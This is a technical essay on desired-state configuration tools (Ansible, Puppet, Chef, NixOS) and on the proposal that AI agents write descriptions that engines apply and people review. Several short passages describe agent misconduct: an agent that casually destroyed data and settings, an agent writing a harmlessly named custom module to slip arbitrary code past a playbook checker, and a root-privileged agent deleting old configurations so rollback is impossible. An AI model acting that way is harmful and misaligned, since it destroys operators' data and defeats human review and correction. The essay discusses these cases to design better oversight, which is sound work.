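# Desired-state configuration as a way to specify and check changes made by AI agents

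## Describing an end state instead of listing the steps

In desired-state configuration, a person writes a *desired-state description*, or description, of how a computer system should end up. A program called an *engine* compares the description with the actual system and carries out whatever steps are needed to make the system match it. Mark Burgess introduced the idea to system administration in 1993 with the tool Cfengine. Puppet (2005) and Ansible (2012) also configure individual machines. Terraform (2014) creates and changes the servers, networks and databases that companies rent from cloud providers, and Kubernetes keeps packaged programs running across many machines. Administrators usually keep their descriptions in versioned files, as programmers do with source code, and call this *infrastructure as code* (IaC).

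The older way to configure a machine is to write a script, a list of commands that the machine carries out in order. An *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, can either issue commands or describe the desired end state. With a shell and the right passwords, it will type commands much as an administrator would. Several companies and engineers now propose that agents write descriptions instead and let an engine make the changes.

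### One task, done twice

A web service reads its settings from a file, `/etc/web.conf`, each time it starts. One of them is the port, the number under which other programs reach the service. The file has two lines:

```
host=0.0.0.0
port=80
```

The task is to make the service listen on port 8080. The quick way is a shell line that appends the new setting to the file:

```
echo "port=8080" >> /etc/web.conf
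```

The other way is a task for Ansible, whose engine works through modules, small programs that each look after one kind of thing. The module `lineinfile` looks after single lines in text files:

```
- name: Ensure the service listens on port 8080
  ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/web.conf
    regexp: '^port='
    line: port=8080
```

Ansible documents nearly the same task for the Apache web server. The pattern in the `regexp` entry matches any line beginning with "port=". The module replaces the last matching line with the wanted one, or adds it if no line matches.

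Now run each version twice. Suppose the connection then drops at the very end of the second run, before any report comes back, so that the operator can't tell whether the run went through and starts a third. The `host` line stays the same throughout. The rest of the file looks like this:

```
                      shell line     Ansible task

start                 port=80        port=80

first run             port=80        port=8080
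                      port=8080

second run            port=80        port=8080
                      port=8080
                      port=8080

crash, third run      port=80        port=8080
                      port=8080
                      port=8080
                      port=8080
```

A service that finds four port lines may use the first value, use the last, or refuse to start, depending on how it was written. A crash partway through the write would be worse, though it is unlikely for a line this short. An append that stops after seven characters leaves `port=80`, which is a valid setting but the wrong one. By default, the Ansible module replaces files atomically, so a program reading the file gets either the old version or the new one, never a mix. Some systems don't allow this, for example when the file is mounted into a Docker container.

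The Ansible task can do worse than the shell script when a run is interrupted. The service reads its file only when it starts, so it has to be restarted after the edit. The shell script does this with a second command. Ansible usually uses a *handler*, a task that runs only when another task reports a change, to avoid unnecessary restarts. If a run fails between the edit and the restart and is then started again, the shell script appends the line again and restarts the service, which picks up the new port if it uses the last port value in its file. The Ansible task finds the right line already in place and reports no change, so the handler never runs and the service keeps listening on port 80.

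Ansible's *Error handling in playbooks* describes a similar case: if a later task fails, the service may keep running with its old settings even though the file has changed. Burton (2014), in *ansible fails to restart if handler is broken?*, reported the whole sequence happening in practice. He had mistyped the name of the handler that restarts the service. The first run updated the file and stopped with an error, and the second run didn't restart the service because the file was already correct. Burton called this a bug. Michael DeHaan, a founder of Ansible, didn't see how it was one and suggested an option that forces handlers to run. Another user objected that the option helps only if someone sets it before the failure, when nobody expects to need it. OpenStack-Ansible, a project that installs cloud software with Ansible, later turned the option on by default. Another approach is to mark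 the file task as always changed, as an example in Ansible's *Handlers* does, but the service then restarts on every run, even when it doesn't need to. Burton suggested restoring the old file after a failure, but he soon saw that nobody can reliably undo every kind of change a task might make, such as a call to an outside service.

### States, scripts and descriptions

Some notation helps show precisely what went wrong. Let S be the set of all states the system can be in, where a state includes every file, running process and open port. A script takes the system from one state to another, so it is a function f from S to S. A description is a subset D of S that contains the acceptable end states. For the Ansible task, D contains every state in which the last line of `/etc/web.conf` that begins with "port=" reads `port=8080`. The engine takes a description D and a current state s and produces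 a new state, E_D(s).

An operation is *idempotent* if its second run changes nothing that the first did not:

f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s.

The shell line fails this test and the Ansible task passes it. An operation is *convergent* if running it repeatedly from any state in a given set B brings the system to the desired state and keeps it there. In symbols, there is a k such that fⁿ(s) lies in D for every s in B and every n ≥ k. For the Ansible task, k is 1 and B contains the states in which the file exists, because by default the module fails when the file is missing. Couch and Chiarini, in *A Theory of Closure Operators*, define the term in nearly the same way for Cfengine, but add that the guarantee holds only while nobody works against the operation. For example, an operation that limits the number of running processes will never settle if a user keeps starting new ones.

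Idempotence and convergence are different properties, and neither implies the other, though people often use the words interchangeably. A command that does nothing is idempotent, but it doesn't converge on any particular state. A routine can also be convergent without being idempotent. Suppose it first tunes a web server if there is one, then installs a web server if there is none. On an empty machine, the first run only installs the server, because there is nothing to tune yet, and the second run tunes it. The routine is convergent with k = 2, but it isn't idempotent because the second run changes the result of the first.

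An idempotent task can also fall short of the operator's goal. The shell line left behind a file with `port=80` at the top and three lines of `port=8080` below it. If the Ansible task runs on this file, the module checks only the last matching line, finds it correct and reports that nothing needs changing. Later runs will report the same. If the service uses the first port value it finds, it will keep listening on port 80. *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* sets the target of convergence from arbitrary starting states. Strictly speaking, the Ansible task meets that target here, because the file already belongs to D. But D differs from the set the operator cared about, W, which contains all states in which the service accepts connections on port 8080.

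Couch and Chiarini give a reason to be cautious about shrinking D to a single, fully specified file. They distinguish the states an operation can produce from the larger set of states it will accept. Most Cfengine operations accept only what they would have produced themselves, so if an administrator installs a web server with Cfengine and a colleague then tunes it by hand, the next run wipes out the tuning. An operation that accepts more states leaves the colleague's work alone. The port task is this kind of operation because it places no conditions on the rest of the file, so it also accepts the stray `port=80`.

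The *frame* is the part of the system that a change must not alter. If s(v) is the value of an item v before the change and s′(v) is its value afterwards, then s′(v) = s(v) must hold for every item in the frame. The *path* is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ between start and end.

D, the set of acceptable end states, includes neither the frame (what should stay as it was) nor the path (how the system gets to the end state). Suppose an engine satisfies the port description by replacing the whole file with the single line `port=8080`. The end state is in D, but the `host` setting is gone. D can't require other settings to stay as they were, because a set of end states contains no information about the starting state. To protect the frame, someone has to either write the values of all the other items into the description, which is roughly what the Nix system does for a whole machine, or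 compare the states before and after. Similarly, end states don't record the path taken to reach them. Some services accept a new setting either while they run or through a file and a restart. Both routes lead to the same configuration, but the restart disconnects every user who is connected at the time.

### Positive specification

A description of an end state is a *positive specification*, which states what must become true. Work on agent safety often starts instead with what an agent must not do. *AgentSpec* (2025), for example, models an agent's run as a sequence of states and actions and treats keeping the agent within defined safety constraints as a critical challenge.

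A list of forbidden commands always permits an agent to do nothing. Suppose the rules for the port task are to delete no files, leave the firewall alone, and not restart the database. An agent that does nothing obeys all three, and so does an agent that sets the port to 8081. With a description of the end state, doing nothing is enough only if the system is already in D. Ansible's *Glossary* illustrates this with the request "put me in California", where the steps depend on where the person is, and someone who is already there need not move.

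Prohibitions remain useful, because a description of the end state alone permits any way of reaching it. An engine could erase the disk, reinstall the machine, write the right port line at the end and still satisfy D. But a list of forbidden *commands* is a poor way to rule out a result, because the person who writes it must think of every way to produce that result. A file can lose its contents through `rm`, a misplaced `>` or three lines of Python. The condition "this file still has the contents it had before" covers every case. There is therefore a case for writing even the prohibitions as conditions on states, where that is possible.

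### The proposal for agents

Infrastructure as Code's *why i use infra code with agents* describes how an agent behaved without a desired-state engine while a practitioner was building a private server on Amazon's cloud. Working directly through Amazon's command-line tool, the agent needed several tries to find a command that worked, and it casually destroyed data and application settings. When asked for a minor change, it replaced a solid implementation with a slower, less reliable one. The practitioner's remedy was to have the agent write infrastructure code instead. This is one person's experience with one small system.

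As a procedure, the proposal has five steps:

1. The agent turns a person's request into a description.
2. The engine compares the description with the actual system and computes a *plan*, a list of the creations, changes and deletions it would make.
3. A person, or a program that checks rules, reads the description and the plan and accepts or rejects them.
4. The engine applies the accepted plan.
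5. The engine compares actual and desired state again. If they differ, the procedure starts over.

Pulumi's *what is agentic infrastructure* describes much the same routine. The agent looks at what is running, writes the code, previews its effect, checks it against the organisation's policies and submits it for human review. If a security scan fails, the agent corrects the code and tries again. Crossplane adds rules that apply when a change is executed, for instance that changes to production systems need approval during office hours. Microsoft (2026) emphasises that infrastructure code provides a version history, plans that people can review, and a way to repair *drift*, a difference between description and system caused by changes made outside the engine. All three promote tools of this kind, so their pages are better read as statements of the proposal than as evidence for it. Microsoft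 also sketches agents that work either through infrastructure code or directly through the cloud's programming interfaces, and working directly would bypass the engine.

The argument behind the proposal rests on three premises.

1. *Anyone can test an end state.* Whether the new state lies in D is a question about that state alone. The tester needn't know which commands ran, or in what order.
2. *Engineers can verify one engine for all descriptions.* They need to show once that E_D(s) lies in D for every description D in the language and every permitted starting state s. An agent that writes scripts produces a new function f each time, and each one needs its own test or proof.
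3. *A reviewer can inspect a plan before anything happens.* A script has no such list. To learn what it does, the reviewer has to read it closely or run it.

If all three hold, a reviewer who trusts the engine needs to judge only the description and the plan, which are both shorter and more regular than an arbitrary program.

The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because one can also test the end state of a shell script by trying to connect to port 8080 after the `echo` line and a restart. The advantage of a description is that the test exists before the change does, and the engine can repeat it every hour for years. The drawback is that the built-in test checks for D rather than W, which a connection attempt would have tested.

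The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *Rehearsal* (2015), a verification tool for Puppet, checks individual descriptions rather than the engine itself, and only those without `exec`, the entry that runs arbitrary commands. Proofs about an engine do exist for some Kubernetes *controllers*, programs that keep comparing actual with desired state and correcting the difference. A proof also has to make assumptions about the engine's environment. Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016) consider it crucial that a configuration still converges when, for example, the network fails during the download of a package. An engine that is correct only when there are no faults would give the argument only limited support.

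As for the third premise, a plan is a prediction. Ansible's equivalent is a dry run, which Ansible warns does not account for unexpected command failures or cascading effects of changes, and should not replace a good staging environment. The practitioner with the private server tests changes on a disposable copy. This also works for scripts, but it requires building the copy. The practitioner also says that infrastructure code by itself "isn't enough" to make agents' changes reliable.

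A desired-state engine can carry out only what its language can express. In Google's *Imperative vs. Declarative Change Workflows*, a podcast episode, Niccolo' Cascarano, a reliability engineer at Google, gives the example of an emergency that requires a one-off data migration. If the engine doesn't already support it, nobody will add support in time, and a script is probably the better choice. Dominic Hutton of HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, also uses scripts for quick, short-lived jobs. Both lean towards descriptions as systems grow. Cascarano explains that when two scripts change the same resource, each must be written to account for the other's logic, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of scripts. Descriptions avoid this because each process adds its part to one shared statement of the intended state, and a single engine rolls out the result.

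### Four questions

A change can go wrong in four separate places, so there are four questions to put to any system of this kind:

1. *Does the description match what the person wanted?* Every state in D should also be in W.
2. *Does the engine reach what the description requires?* The end state E_D(s) should be in D.
3. *Does everything else stay as it was?* Every item in the frame should have the same value before and after.
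4. *Does the change avoid harm on the way?* Every state on the path, from s₀ to sₙ, should be one that the operator can tolerate.

An engine's success settles only the second question. When Ansible reports that the port task succeeded, the operator knows that the last port line in the file reads `port=8080`. The answer to the first question is bad, because D includes states in which the service still listens on port 80. Adding a working connection on port 8080 to the requirements would fix that, if the engine can check for one. The answer to the third is good for the file, but only because the module is designed to edit a single line; the description didn't require that. The fourth depends on facts the task doesn't include. The restart disconnects anyone using the service, and if the firewall still blocks port 8080, nobody outside can reach the service until someone opens the port.

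Some experimental evidence shows how an agent's errors change when a program takes over the steps. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, built an interface through which a language model operates Word, Excel and PowerPoint by naming results. The model declares that a scrollbar should be at 80 percent instead of dragging it and checking the screen after each movement. To turn the background of every slide blue, it names two controls, "Blue" and "Apply to All", instead of clicking through six in the right order. The success rate was 29.6 percentage points higher than that of a leading agent that worked by clicking, a relative gain of 67 percent, which implies a rise from about 44 percent to about 74 percent. One shouldn't expect a gain that large over shell commands, because language models are poor at clicking and a shell already takes text. Many of the clicking agent's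 failures came from misread screens and missed controls, whereas over 80.9 percent of the failures with the new interface were what Wang and colleagues call policy failures, such as misunderstanding the task.

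## Puppet and Ansible, and whether a second run changes anything

Cfengine corrects the files and settings that its description covers, whatever condition the machine is in. Steve Traugott took the opposite approach with ISconf, a tool he began in 1994 when he had to bring 300 machines at a bank under control. ISconf keeps a journal of every change an administrator makes to a class of machines. To build another machine of that class, it starts from the same disk image and replays the journal in the same order.

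### Repair or replay

Suppose an administrator installs package foo, tests it, and installs package bar some weeks later. Every new machine then gets foo before bar, because that order is known to work. Existing machines hold a marker file for each completed step, so ISconf doesn't repeat it. New steps always go at the end of the journal, because if someone edited an old step, new machines would get the edited version while existing machines kept the original.

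Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, argue that the order of changes matters because an administration tool runs on the same disk that it changes, so a new library or interpreter can alter what the tool's next step does. Their example is Cfengine upgrading itself from version 1 to version 2. It has to install the new program before it fetches a configuration file in the new syntax. If it fetches the file first, the old program can't read it, and the tool that should repair the machine stops working. They conclude that no language seems able to describe the managed contents of a disk fully while ignoring order and history, unless the description contains the whole disk.

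Many changes are independent of each other, but it takes work to find out which. Two packages may install different versions of the same library even though neither lists the other as a dependency. Testing every order is impractical. Eight changes can run in 40,320 orders, which would take 4.6 years to test at an hour each, and one of Traugott and Brown's builds had 121 steps. The order in which the administrator first made and tested the changes is already known.

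Burgess disagrees, and in *3 Myths and 3 Challenges* he lists "ordered sequential control" among the myths of system administration. He calls it fragile because it depends on the beginning instead of the end. A replayed step gives the tested result only if the machine is in the state that the journal assumes. If a user edited a file yesterday, today's step runs on an untested state, and nothing in the journal restores the file. Cfengine would restore it if its description covers that file. *The Maelstrom* (Couch and Daniels, 2001) applied the same idea to network troubleshooting, replacing decision trees with scripts that change a setting only when it is incorrect.

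Traugott and Brown concede that a tool like Cfengine detects and repairs deviations, whereas an ISconf site needs separate monitoring and generally rebuilds a machine that has deviated. They present their theory as a set of hypotheses, and the evidence for it comes mostly from their own installations. They also report a weakness of replay. The same list of packages can build a machine today and fail a few weeks later because the public package servers have replaced the old versions with newer ones, so the journal has to specify every package's version. The log of an agent's shell session could also serve as a journal, but it would include all the agent's mistakes.

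The strongest argument that the order of changes matters concerns the files that the description leaves out. Two machines can agree on every managed file and still differ elsewhere, and the difference may have no effect until the next change is applied. But this argument shows only that an administrator can't assume order is irrelevant. A program may be able to work out whether order matters for a particular description.

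### Looking for a machine on which the order matters

A Puppet description, called a *manifest*, lists *resources* such as packages, files and user accounts. The author states which resources must come before which, and Puppet may process the others in any order. An author could make the order predictable by putting every resource in a fixed sequence, but then manifests by different people might not combine. If one manifest installs the tool `m4` before `make` and another installs `make` before `m4`, Puppet finds a circular dependency and won't run them together, even though either order would work.

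*Rehearsal* checks whether a manifest states enough dependencies. It works in three steps:

1. It translates each resource into a small program that creates, copies, deletes and tests files and directories. For a package, it asks the operating system's package manager for the list of files and models the installation as the creation of those files.
2. It works out which orders the stated dependencies allow.
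3. It asks a *solver*, a program that either finds values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, for a starting state from which two allowed orders lead to different results.

If e_p(s) is the result of running the resources in order p from state s, the solver searches for

a state s and two allowed orders p and q such that e_p(s) ≠ e_q(s).

An error also counts as a result. If the solver finds such a state, the manifest is unpredictable on a machine in that state. If it proves that no such state exists, the manifest is *deterministic*, meaning that from any given starting state, every allowed order has the same result.

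The solver can cover all starting states because the small programs contain no loops and depend on a limited number of paths. But deleting a directory, or testing whether it is empty, depends on files not named in the manifest. Rehearsal therefore adds an invented file to each such directory, so that the solver also covers the case where the directory contains something unexpected.

A common mistake shows what the solver finds. This manifest installs the Apache web server and replaces the settings file for its default site:

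```
package {'apache2': ensure => present }
file {'/etc/apache2/sites-available/000-default.conf':
  content => '...'
}
```

The author has stated no dependency between the two, so there are two allowed orders. On a machine without Apache they go like this:

```
              package first            file first

start         no Apache                no Apache

step 1        Apache and its           error: the directory
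              default file exist       doesn't exist yet

step 2        the new file replaces
              the default file
```

Both orders work on a machine that already has Apache, so an author who tests the manifest there will never see the error. It appears only on a new machine, and only if Puppet happens to start with the file. The author can fix it by adding one line that states that the package comes before the file.

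Traugott and Brown faced the same problem with the number of orders, and Rehearsal avoids most of it by finding resources that can be applied in either order. The usual test is that neither resource writes anything that the other reads or writes. That test is nearly useless here because almost every package ensures that directories such as `/usr/bin` exist, which looks like several packages writing to the same place. Rehearsal therefore treats "create this directory unless it exists" as a separate kind of operation, which two packages can perform in either order. It also ignores files that only one resource touches. For example, the git package contains more than 500 files, which can't affect the answer if nothing else in the manifest uses them.

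### From one run to two

A manifest can be deterministic and still fail the second time. This one copies a file and then deletes the original:

```
file {'/dst': source => '/src' }
file {'/src': ensure => absent }
File['/dst'] -> File['/src']
```

The last line puts the copy before the deletion. The first run works, but the second fails because `/src` no longer exists. The combination isn't idempotent, even though each resource is on its own. This happens because the manifest defines the contents of `/dst` by pointing to `/src`, which it also declares absent. In effect, it refers to the starting state, which a set of acceptable end states can't do. If the author wrote the contents directly into the manifest, the second run would succeed.

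To check idempotence, Rehearsal picks one allowed order, joins the resources into a single program e, and uses the solver to look for a starting state on which running e twice differs from running it once. This works only if the manifest is deterministic. If the manifest omits the last line above, Puppet may also delete `/src` first, and the copy then fails every time. Running the program twice in that order gives the same error as running it once, so a checker that picked it would report the manifest as idempotent, even though it isn't in the other order. Puppet may also use one order for the first run and another for the second, so running each order twice wouldn't be a sufficient test either. Once the solver has shown that all orders give the same result, Rehearsal can use any of them for the check.

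Adding a dependency doesn't always help. On Ubuntu 14.04, the compiler for the Go language needed Perl. A manifest might require Go to be present and Perl to be absent, and remove Perl first. If both are on the machine, the first run removes Perl, which also removes Go. The second run installs Go, which brings Perl back, so the third run starts from the same state as the first. No state meets both requirements, so D, in the notation used earlier, is empty and the engine can't converge.

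A manifest that fails on every machine passes both checks. Another Rehearsal check comes closer to testing whether the engine reaches the state the description requires, though it covers only runs that succeed. For a given file, the solver looks for a starting state from which the run succeeds but leaves the file with contents other than those declared, for example because another resource has overwritten it.

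Rehearsal found missing dependencies in six of 13 Puppet configurations from public collections, including one previously unknown bug. Most of the mistakes were of the Apache kind, and one manifest could install a user's login keys before the user existed. After the developers corrected the six, Rehearsal confirmed that they were deterministic and idempotent. Four configurations took more than ten minutes to check without the search for resources whose order doesn't matter, and two still did with it. Once the tool also dropped irrelevant files, the order check took less than two seconds on every configuration and the idempotence check less than one. These times exclude fetching the package lists, which can take several seconds. An earlier prototype that installed the resources in different orders inside containers needed several hours for manifests with fewer than ten resources.

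Thirteen configurations is a small sample, and the solver can be slow. In an artificial test with six unordered resources that all write to the same file, it took more than two minutes. The developers think such cases are very unlikely in practice, and Puppet rejects the simplest version. A more serious limitation is that the proof applies only to a model of the machine. Many packages run a script after installation that creates further files, and the package manager's list doesn't include them. The developers also had to leave out configurations that run shell commands through `exec`.

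### Testing on running machines

Tests that run a configuration can cover its shell commands. *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code* describes how Hummer and colleagues ran such tests for Chef, a tool similar to Puppet that runs its tasks in a fixed order. Their program stopped each configuration after a given task and restarted it from the beginning, then repeated the process for other stopping points, using a fresh container for each. It recorded files, packages, services, open ports and user accounts before and after every task. A task failed the test if, after succeeding once, it failed or changed the system again on a later run. The researchers allowed changes that only finished something already under way, such as a database going from "booting" to "started".

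The researchers tested 298 Chef configurations with 3,671 test cases and found that 263 of 4,112 tasks weren't idempotent. These tasks occurred in 92 of the configurations, or 31 percent. That figure isn't an estimate for Chef configurations in general, because the researchers chose popular configurations and made sure that some contained scripts. The 298 also include several versions of some configurations, and only 161 are distinct, so a mistake that survived from one version to the next could count more than once. One configuration had two faulty tasks in each of ten successive versions.

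The most instructive failure was in a configuration for the web server Tomcat, which people had downloaded more than 2,000 times. Three of its 25 tasks matter here:

- Task 16 copies settings files into a directory as the user `tomcat`, but only if the file `tomcat6.conf` doesn't exist yet.
- Task 21 writes one of the same settings files as the administrator, `root`, who then owns it.
- Task 23 creates `tomcat6.conf`.

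After a complete run, `tomcat6.conf` exists, so the next run skips task 16 and succeeds. If a run stops between tasks 21 and 23, the next run repeats task 16 and fails because `tomcat` can't overwrite a file owned by `root`. Of 23 test cases, only the two that stopped between these tasks failed. An operator who ran the whole configuration twice would have concluded that it was idempotent. Agents should expect similar failures, because a time limit or lost connection can interrupt them at any point.

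Of the 263 faulty tasks, 90 were script tasks. Another 66 were tasks that start or stop services, which often contain custom commands too. One bug was in Chef itself. When a configuration assigned a directory to a user who didn't exist, Chef created the directory with the wrong owner on the first run and reported the error only on the second. Chef's developers confirmed the bug. An engine's own building blocks can therefore be faulty, and a proof about a description would not reveal this if it rests on the assumption that they are correct.

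Puppet is harder to test by running it because the order in which it applies resources can vary. Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar (2016), in *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts*, address this problem with Citac, a tool that runs Puppet configurations in containers. Sotiropoulos, Mitropoulos and Spinellis (2019), in *Detecting Missing Dependencies and Notifiers in Puppet Programs*, object that Citac adds a lot of overhead, requires changes to Puppet's engine and can't handle configurations that don't run in a container.

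Their own method needs only one run. While Puppet runs, a standard Linux tool records every request that Puppet and its subprocesses make to the operating system. Puppet also logs when it starts and finishes each resource, so the researchers can tell which resource wrote a file and which one read it. If one resource reads what another has written and the manifest doesn't specify an order between them, the method reports a missing dependency. This also works for shell commands, because the method records their effects and doesn't require parsing their text.

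The same record also shows missing *notifiers*, which do in Puppet what handlers do in Ansible. One manifest for a time service was supposed to restart it whenever either of two settings files changed. The manifest's author had written a condition that compared a file path with the value "true". The two are never equal, so the second file was left off the list. The service could start before that file was in place, and it didn't restart when the file changed later. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an outage at GitHub that began with a missing notifier in its Puppet code. They found 57 previously unknown faults in 30 Puppet modules and sent corrections to 21 projects, 16 of which accepted them. Their tool records only what happens during one run on one machine, so a clean report is weaker evidence than a proof by Rehearsal, but the tool can check configurations that Rehearsal can't read.

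### Ansible and the way back to scripts

Ansible runs tasks in the order they appear in the file, so the Apache mistake would at least show up every time on a new machine. Idempotence depends on the modules and on how the author combines them. The copy-and-delete example fails on its second run in Ansible too.

A typical Ansible module checks the current state before changing it. For instance, `lineinfile` works out what the file should contain and writes it only if the existing text differs. In a dry run, which Ansible calls *check mode*, the module goes through the same steps but stops before writing. This predicts fairly reliably what a single task would change on a machine that nobody else is changing.

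According to Ansible, a dry run misses cascading effects because the earlier tasks in a sequence haven't actually run. For example, a playbook, Ansible's name for a file of tasks, might install a web server and then edit its settings file. On an empty machine, the dry run reports that it would install the server, then reports an error at the second task because the settings file doesn't exist yet. The real run would succeed. According to a contributor to *Questions to ask Yourself*, an online discussion of configuration tools, Puppet's dry run can list everything Puppet manages and everything it would change, but no tool's dry run can show whether the result will be a working service.

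Ansible also has modules that run any command the author likes. The two most common are `command` and `shell`. With `shell`, the script that caused all the trouble in the port example becomes an Ansible task:

```
- name: Ensure the service listens on port 8080
  ansible.builtin.shell: echo "port=8080" >> /etc/web.conf
```

The task has the same name as the `lineinfile` task, and the playbook is valid, but the task adds another line on every run. Ansible can't determine what a command will do, so by default it reports "changed" each time and skips the command in a dry run. A reviewer who relies on the dry run therefore learns nothing about the task that most needs checking.

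Authors can add a condition that tells the engine when to skip a command. In Ansible, `creates` skips a command if a certain file already exists. Chef has a similar entry, `not_if`, and Hummer and colleagues show a configuration that uses it to avoid compiling the language PHP again if the machine already has a program called `php`. But the condition is only a proxy for the real goal. It also holds if the program is outdated or was built with the wrong options, and the engine then skips compilation on every later run.

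People often use this way out. Of 665 public Chef configurations in 2013, 364 contained at least one script. An agent can do the same, and the option is attractive when a module keeps rejecting its input and a shell command would work at once. A program that checks playbooks can easily find `shell` and `command` tasks and pass them to a person, who should review them as scripts. Rejecting them outright would block a good deal of ordinary work. Checking for these two names isn't enough, though, because Ansible also loads modules from a folder next to the playbook. An agent that is allowed to add files there can write its own module, give it a harmless name and put any code inside.

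## Nix, where the description covers the whole system

Traugott and Brown claimed that order and history matter unless the description contains the whole disk. Nix, a package manager that Eelco Dolstra developed as doctoral research, and NixOS, a Linux system built on it, come close to meeting that condition. *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, by Dolstra and Hemel, compares the usual Unix directories `/bin` and `/etc` to data structures that administrators keep changing in place, so that each change starts from what the earlier ones left. NixOS instead builds programs and settings files from the description and puts them next to the old ones.

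### A package as the result of a function

*The Purely Functional Software Deployment Model* (Dolstra, 2006) calls a deployment correct if the software, given identical inputs, behaves the same on the user's machine as on the developer's. Forgotten dependencies often prevent this. If a developer doesn't declare that a program needs Python, the program passes its tests on machines that have Python and fails elsewhere.

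Nix treats a package as the result of a function whose inputs are the source code, the build script, the compiler, the libraries and so on. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of all these inputs and makes it part of the *store path*, the place on disk where it keeps the result. (A store path is a file location and has nothing to do with the path of a change.)

store path = /nix/store/ + hash(all inputs) + name

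The window manager xmonad, for example, might be in `/nix/store/8dpf3wcgkv1i...-xmonad-0.5`. The inputs have inputs of their own, so a change to the compiler's source code also changes the hash of every package built with that compiler. Nix can compute the store path before it builds anything. If the result already exists there, Nix skips the build. If it doesn't, but a trusted server has a prebuilt copy, Nix downloads that.

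Nix never overwrites a package. If installing another program adds version 2.10 of the C library, xmonad keeps using version 2.9, because its program file contains the full store path of that version. Old packages remain until someone runs a clean-up command, which deletes only packages that no remaining configuration refers to.

On Linux, Nix also runs each build in a sandbox that contains only the declared dependencies. The build has no network access, except to download files whose hashes the author has given in advance. A forgotten dependency on Python therefore breaks the build on the developer's machine too. Dolstra, Löh and Pierron (2010), in *NixOS*, report that in seven years they had found no package with an undeclared build-time dependency on another package in the store.

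### One option, from edit to rollback

NixOS applies the same method to settings files, start-up scripts and the kernel. The administrator describes the machine in `/etc/nixos/configuration.nix`. Suppose it includes these two lines:

```
services.sshd.enable = true;
services.sshd.forwardX11 = false;
```

The first line runs the SSH server, through which people log in from other machines. The second stops them from opening graphical programs there and seeing the windows on their own screens. (The names date from 2010. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, shows the SSH options under their current name, `services.openssh`.)

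The administrator changes `false` to `true` and runs `nixos-rebuild switch`. Nix creates a new settings file for the SSH server. The file refers to `xauth`, a small program needed for forwarding, so Nix now builds or downloads that as well. The new hash then spreads to everything that refers to the settings file:

```
                      store path    reason

SSH settings file     new           its text has changed
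SSH start-up job      new           contains the store path of
                                    the settings file
files for /etc        new           link to the start-up job
activation script     new           contains the store path of
                                    the files for /etc
whole system          new           links to the activation script

SSH program           unchanged     same inputs as before
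C library             unchanged     same inputs as before
```

The running system hasn't changed yet. A link named `system` still points to the current configuration, say number 41. Nix adds the new one as number 42 and redirects the link to it in an atomic step. It then runs the *activation script*, which stops services that are no longer in the configuration, starts new ones and restarts those whose start-up jobs have new store paths. The SSH server restarts, while a web server whose job hasn't changed keeps running.

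This prevents many of the missing notifiers that Sotiropoulos and colleagues found in Puppet modules. The start-up job contains the store path of its settings file, so changing the settings always produces a new job, and nobody has to remember to request a restart. This approach doesn't help with shared files such as `/etc/hosts`, which programs read from a fixed location.

To undo the change, the administrator runs `nixos-rebuild --rollback switch`. Nix points the link back to number 41 and runs that configuration's activation script. The SSH server then restarts with its old settings file. If a new configuration doesn't boot, the administrator can select an older one from the boot menu.

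The switch as a whole isn't atomic. While the activation script runs, a database server from the old configuration may briefly work with a web server from the new one. But after a crash, the machine starts with either all of the old configuration or all of the new one. The command `nixos-rebuild boot` avoids the mixture by delaying the change until the next restart. Zwinger points out one exception to these guarantees, which is that NixOS can't update the boot loader's own files atomically.

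NixOS also lets an agent and a person divide the work. Any user can build a configuration, but only the administrator, `root`, can activate it. An agent without administrator rights could therefore write and build a complete system, and a person could try it in a virtual machine before activating it. The command `nixos-rebuild test` activates a configuration without making it the default, so a restart brings back the previous one. An agent with administrator rights can delete the old configurations, which makes it impossible to roll back to them.

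### What happens to whatever the description omits

Zwinger describes a machine on which a configuration tool has installed a package called foo. The administrators no longer need it and delete its entry from the description. With a tool like Ansible, foo stays on the machine until someone applies a description that explicitly removes it. In NixOS, the next system built from the description doesn't contain foo.

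The difference is easy to state in the notation used earlier for the frame. If v is an item that the description doesn't mention, then:

Most tools: s′(v) = s(v)

NixOS: s′(v) = default(v)

A package is usually absent by default. An option defaults to whatever the NixOS module's author chose, which can be surprising. In the 2010 module, `forwardX11` defaults to `true`, so an agent that accidentally drops the line `services.sshd.forwardX11 = false` while rewriting the configuration turns forwarding on. Losing the line that enables SSH is worse, because the next activation stops the server and closes its port in the firewall, locking out an agent that was working over SSH.

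If an agent accidentally deletes a line from an Ansible playbook, the existing machine keeps the setting. That is safer at first, but the mistake may go unnoticed until someone builds a new machine from the playbook months later. The setting also stays when the agent deletes the line on purpose. If the agent tries to close a firewall port by deleting the task that opened it, the port stays open, and a reviewer who reads the playbook has no reason to suspect it.

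The NixOS rule is usually better for an agent's work, because the effect of accidentally leaving out a line appears while people still remember the edit and can restore the previous system with one command. It is poorly suited to machines where even a short interruption causes serious problems. A reviewer of a NixOS configuration also has to check deleted lines as carefully as added ones.

A program can help with this by comparing the store paths in the old and new systems. If the request was to allow X11 forwarding and the web server's job has disappeared, something has gone wrong. Nix doesn't overwrite the files in a store path, so an item with the same path still has the same files. The comparison therefore checks a large part of the frame without any extra description. But it can raise false alarms. For example, a new comment in the C library's source code gives nearly every package a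 new store path, even if no program behaves differently. This makes the comparison much more useful for a small settings change than for an upgrade.

### Data, secrets and shell code

All of this applies only to what Nix builds from the description. Packages that a user installs by hand with `nix-env` belong to that user's profile and survive a change to the system's configuration. NixOS also doesn't manage data that programs modify as they run, such as the contents of `/var`, where databases usually keep their files. If an agent leaves out the line that enables a database server, the server stops but its data remains.

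A rollback doesn't restore data either. If a new version of an application changes the structure of its database tables, a rollback brings back the old version but leaves the tables in the new structure, which the old version may not be able to read. Dolstra and colleagues call this "clearly a difficult problem" and leave it to future work.

Secrets don't belong in the store because Nix lets all users of the machine read every file there, as Zwinger's account of file permissions shows. If an agent writes a password into an option and Nix copies it into a settings file, any program on the machine can read it. Correcting the option creates a new file but leaves the old one in place until the next clean-up. The SSH module's start-up job instead generates its secret key outside the store if the key doesn't exist yet. The description therefore doesn't determine the key, and a rollback won't restore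 an earlier one.

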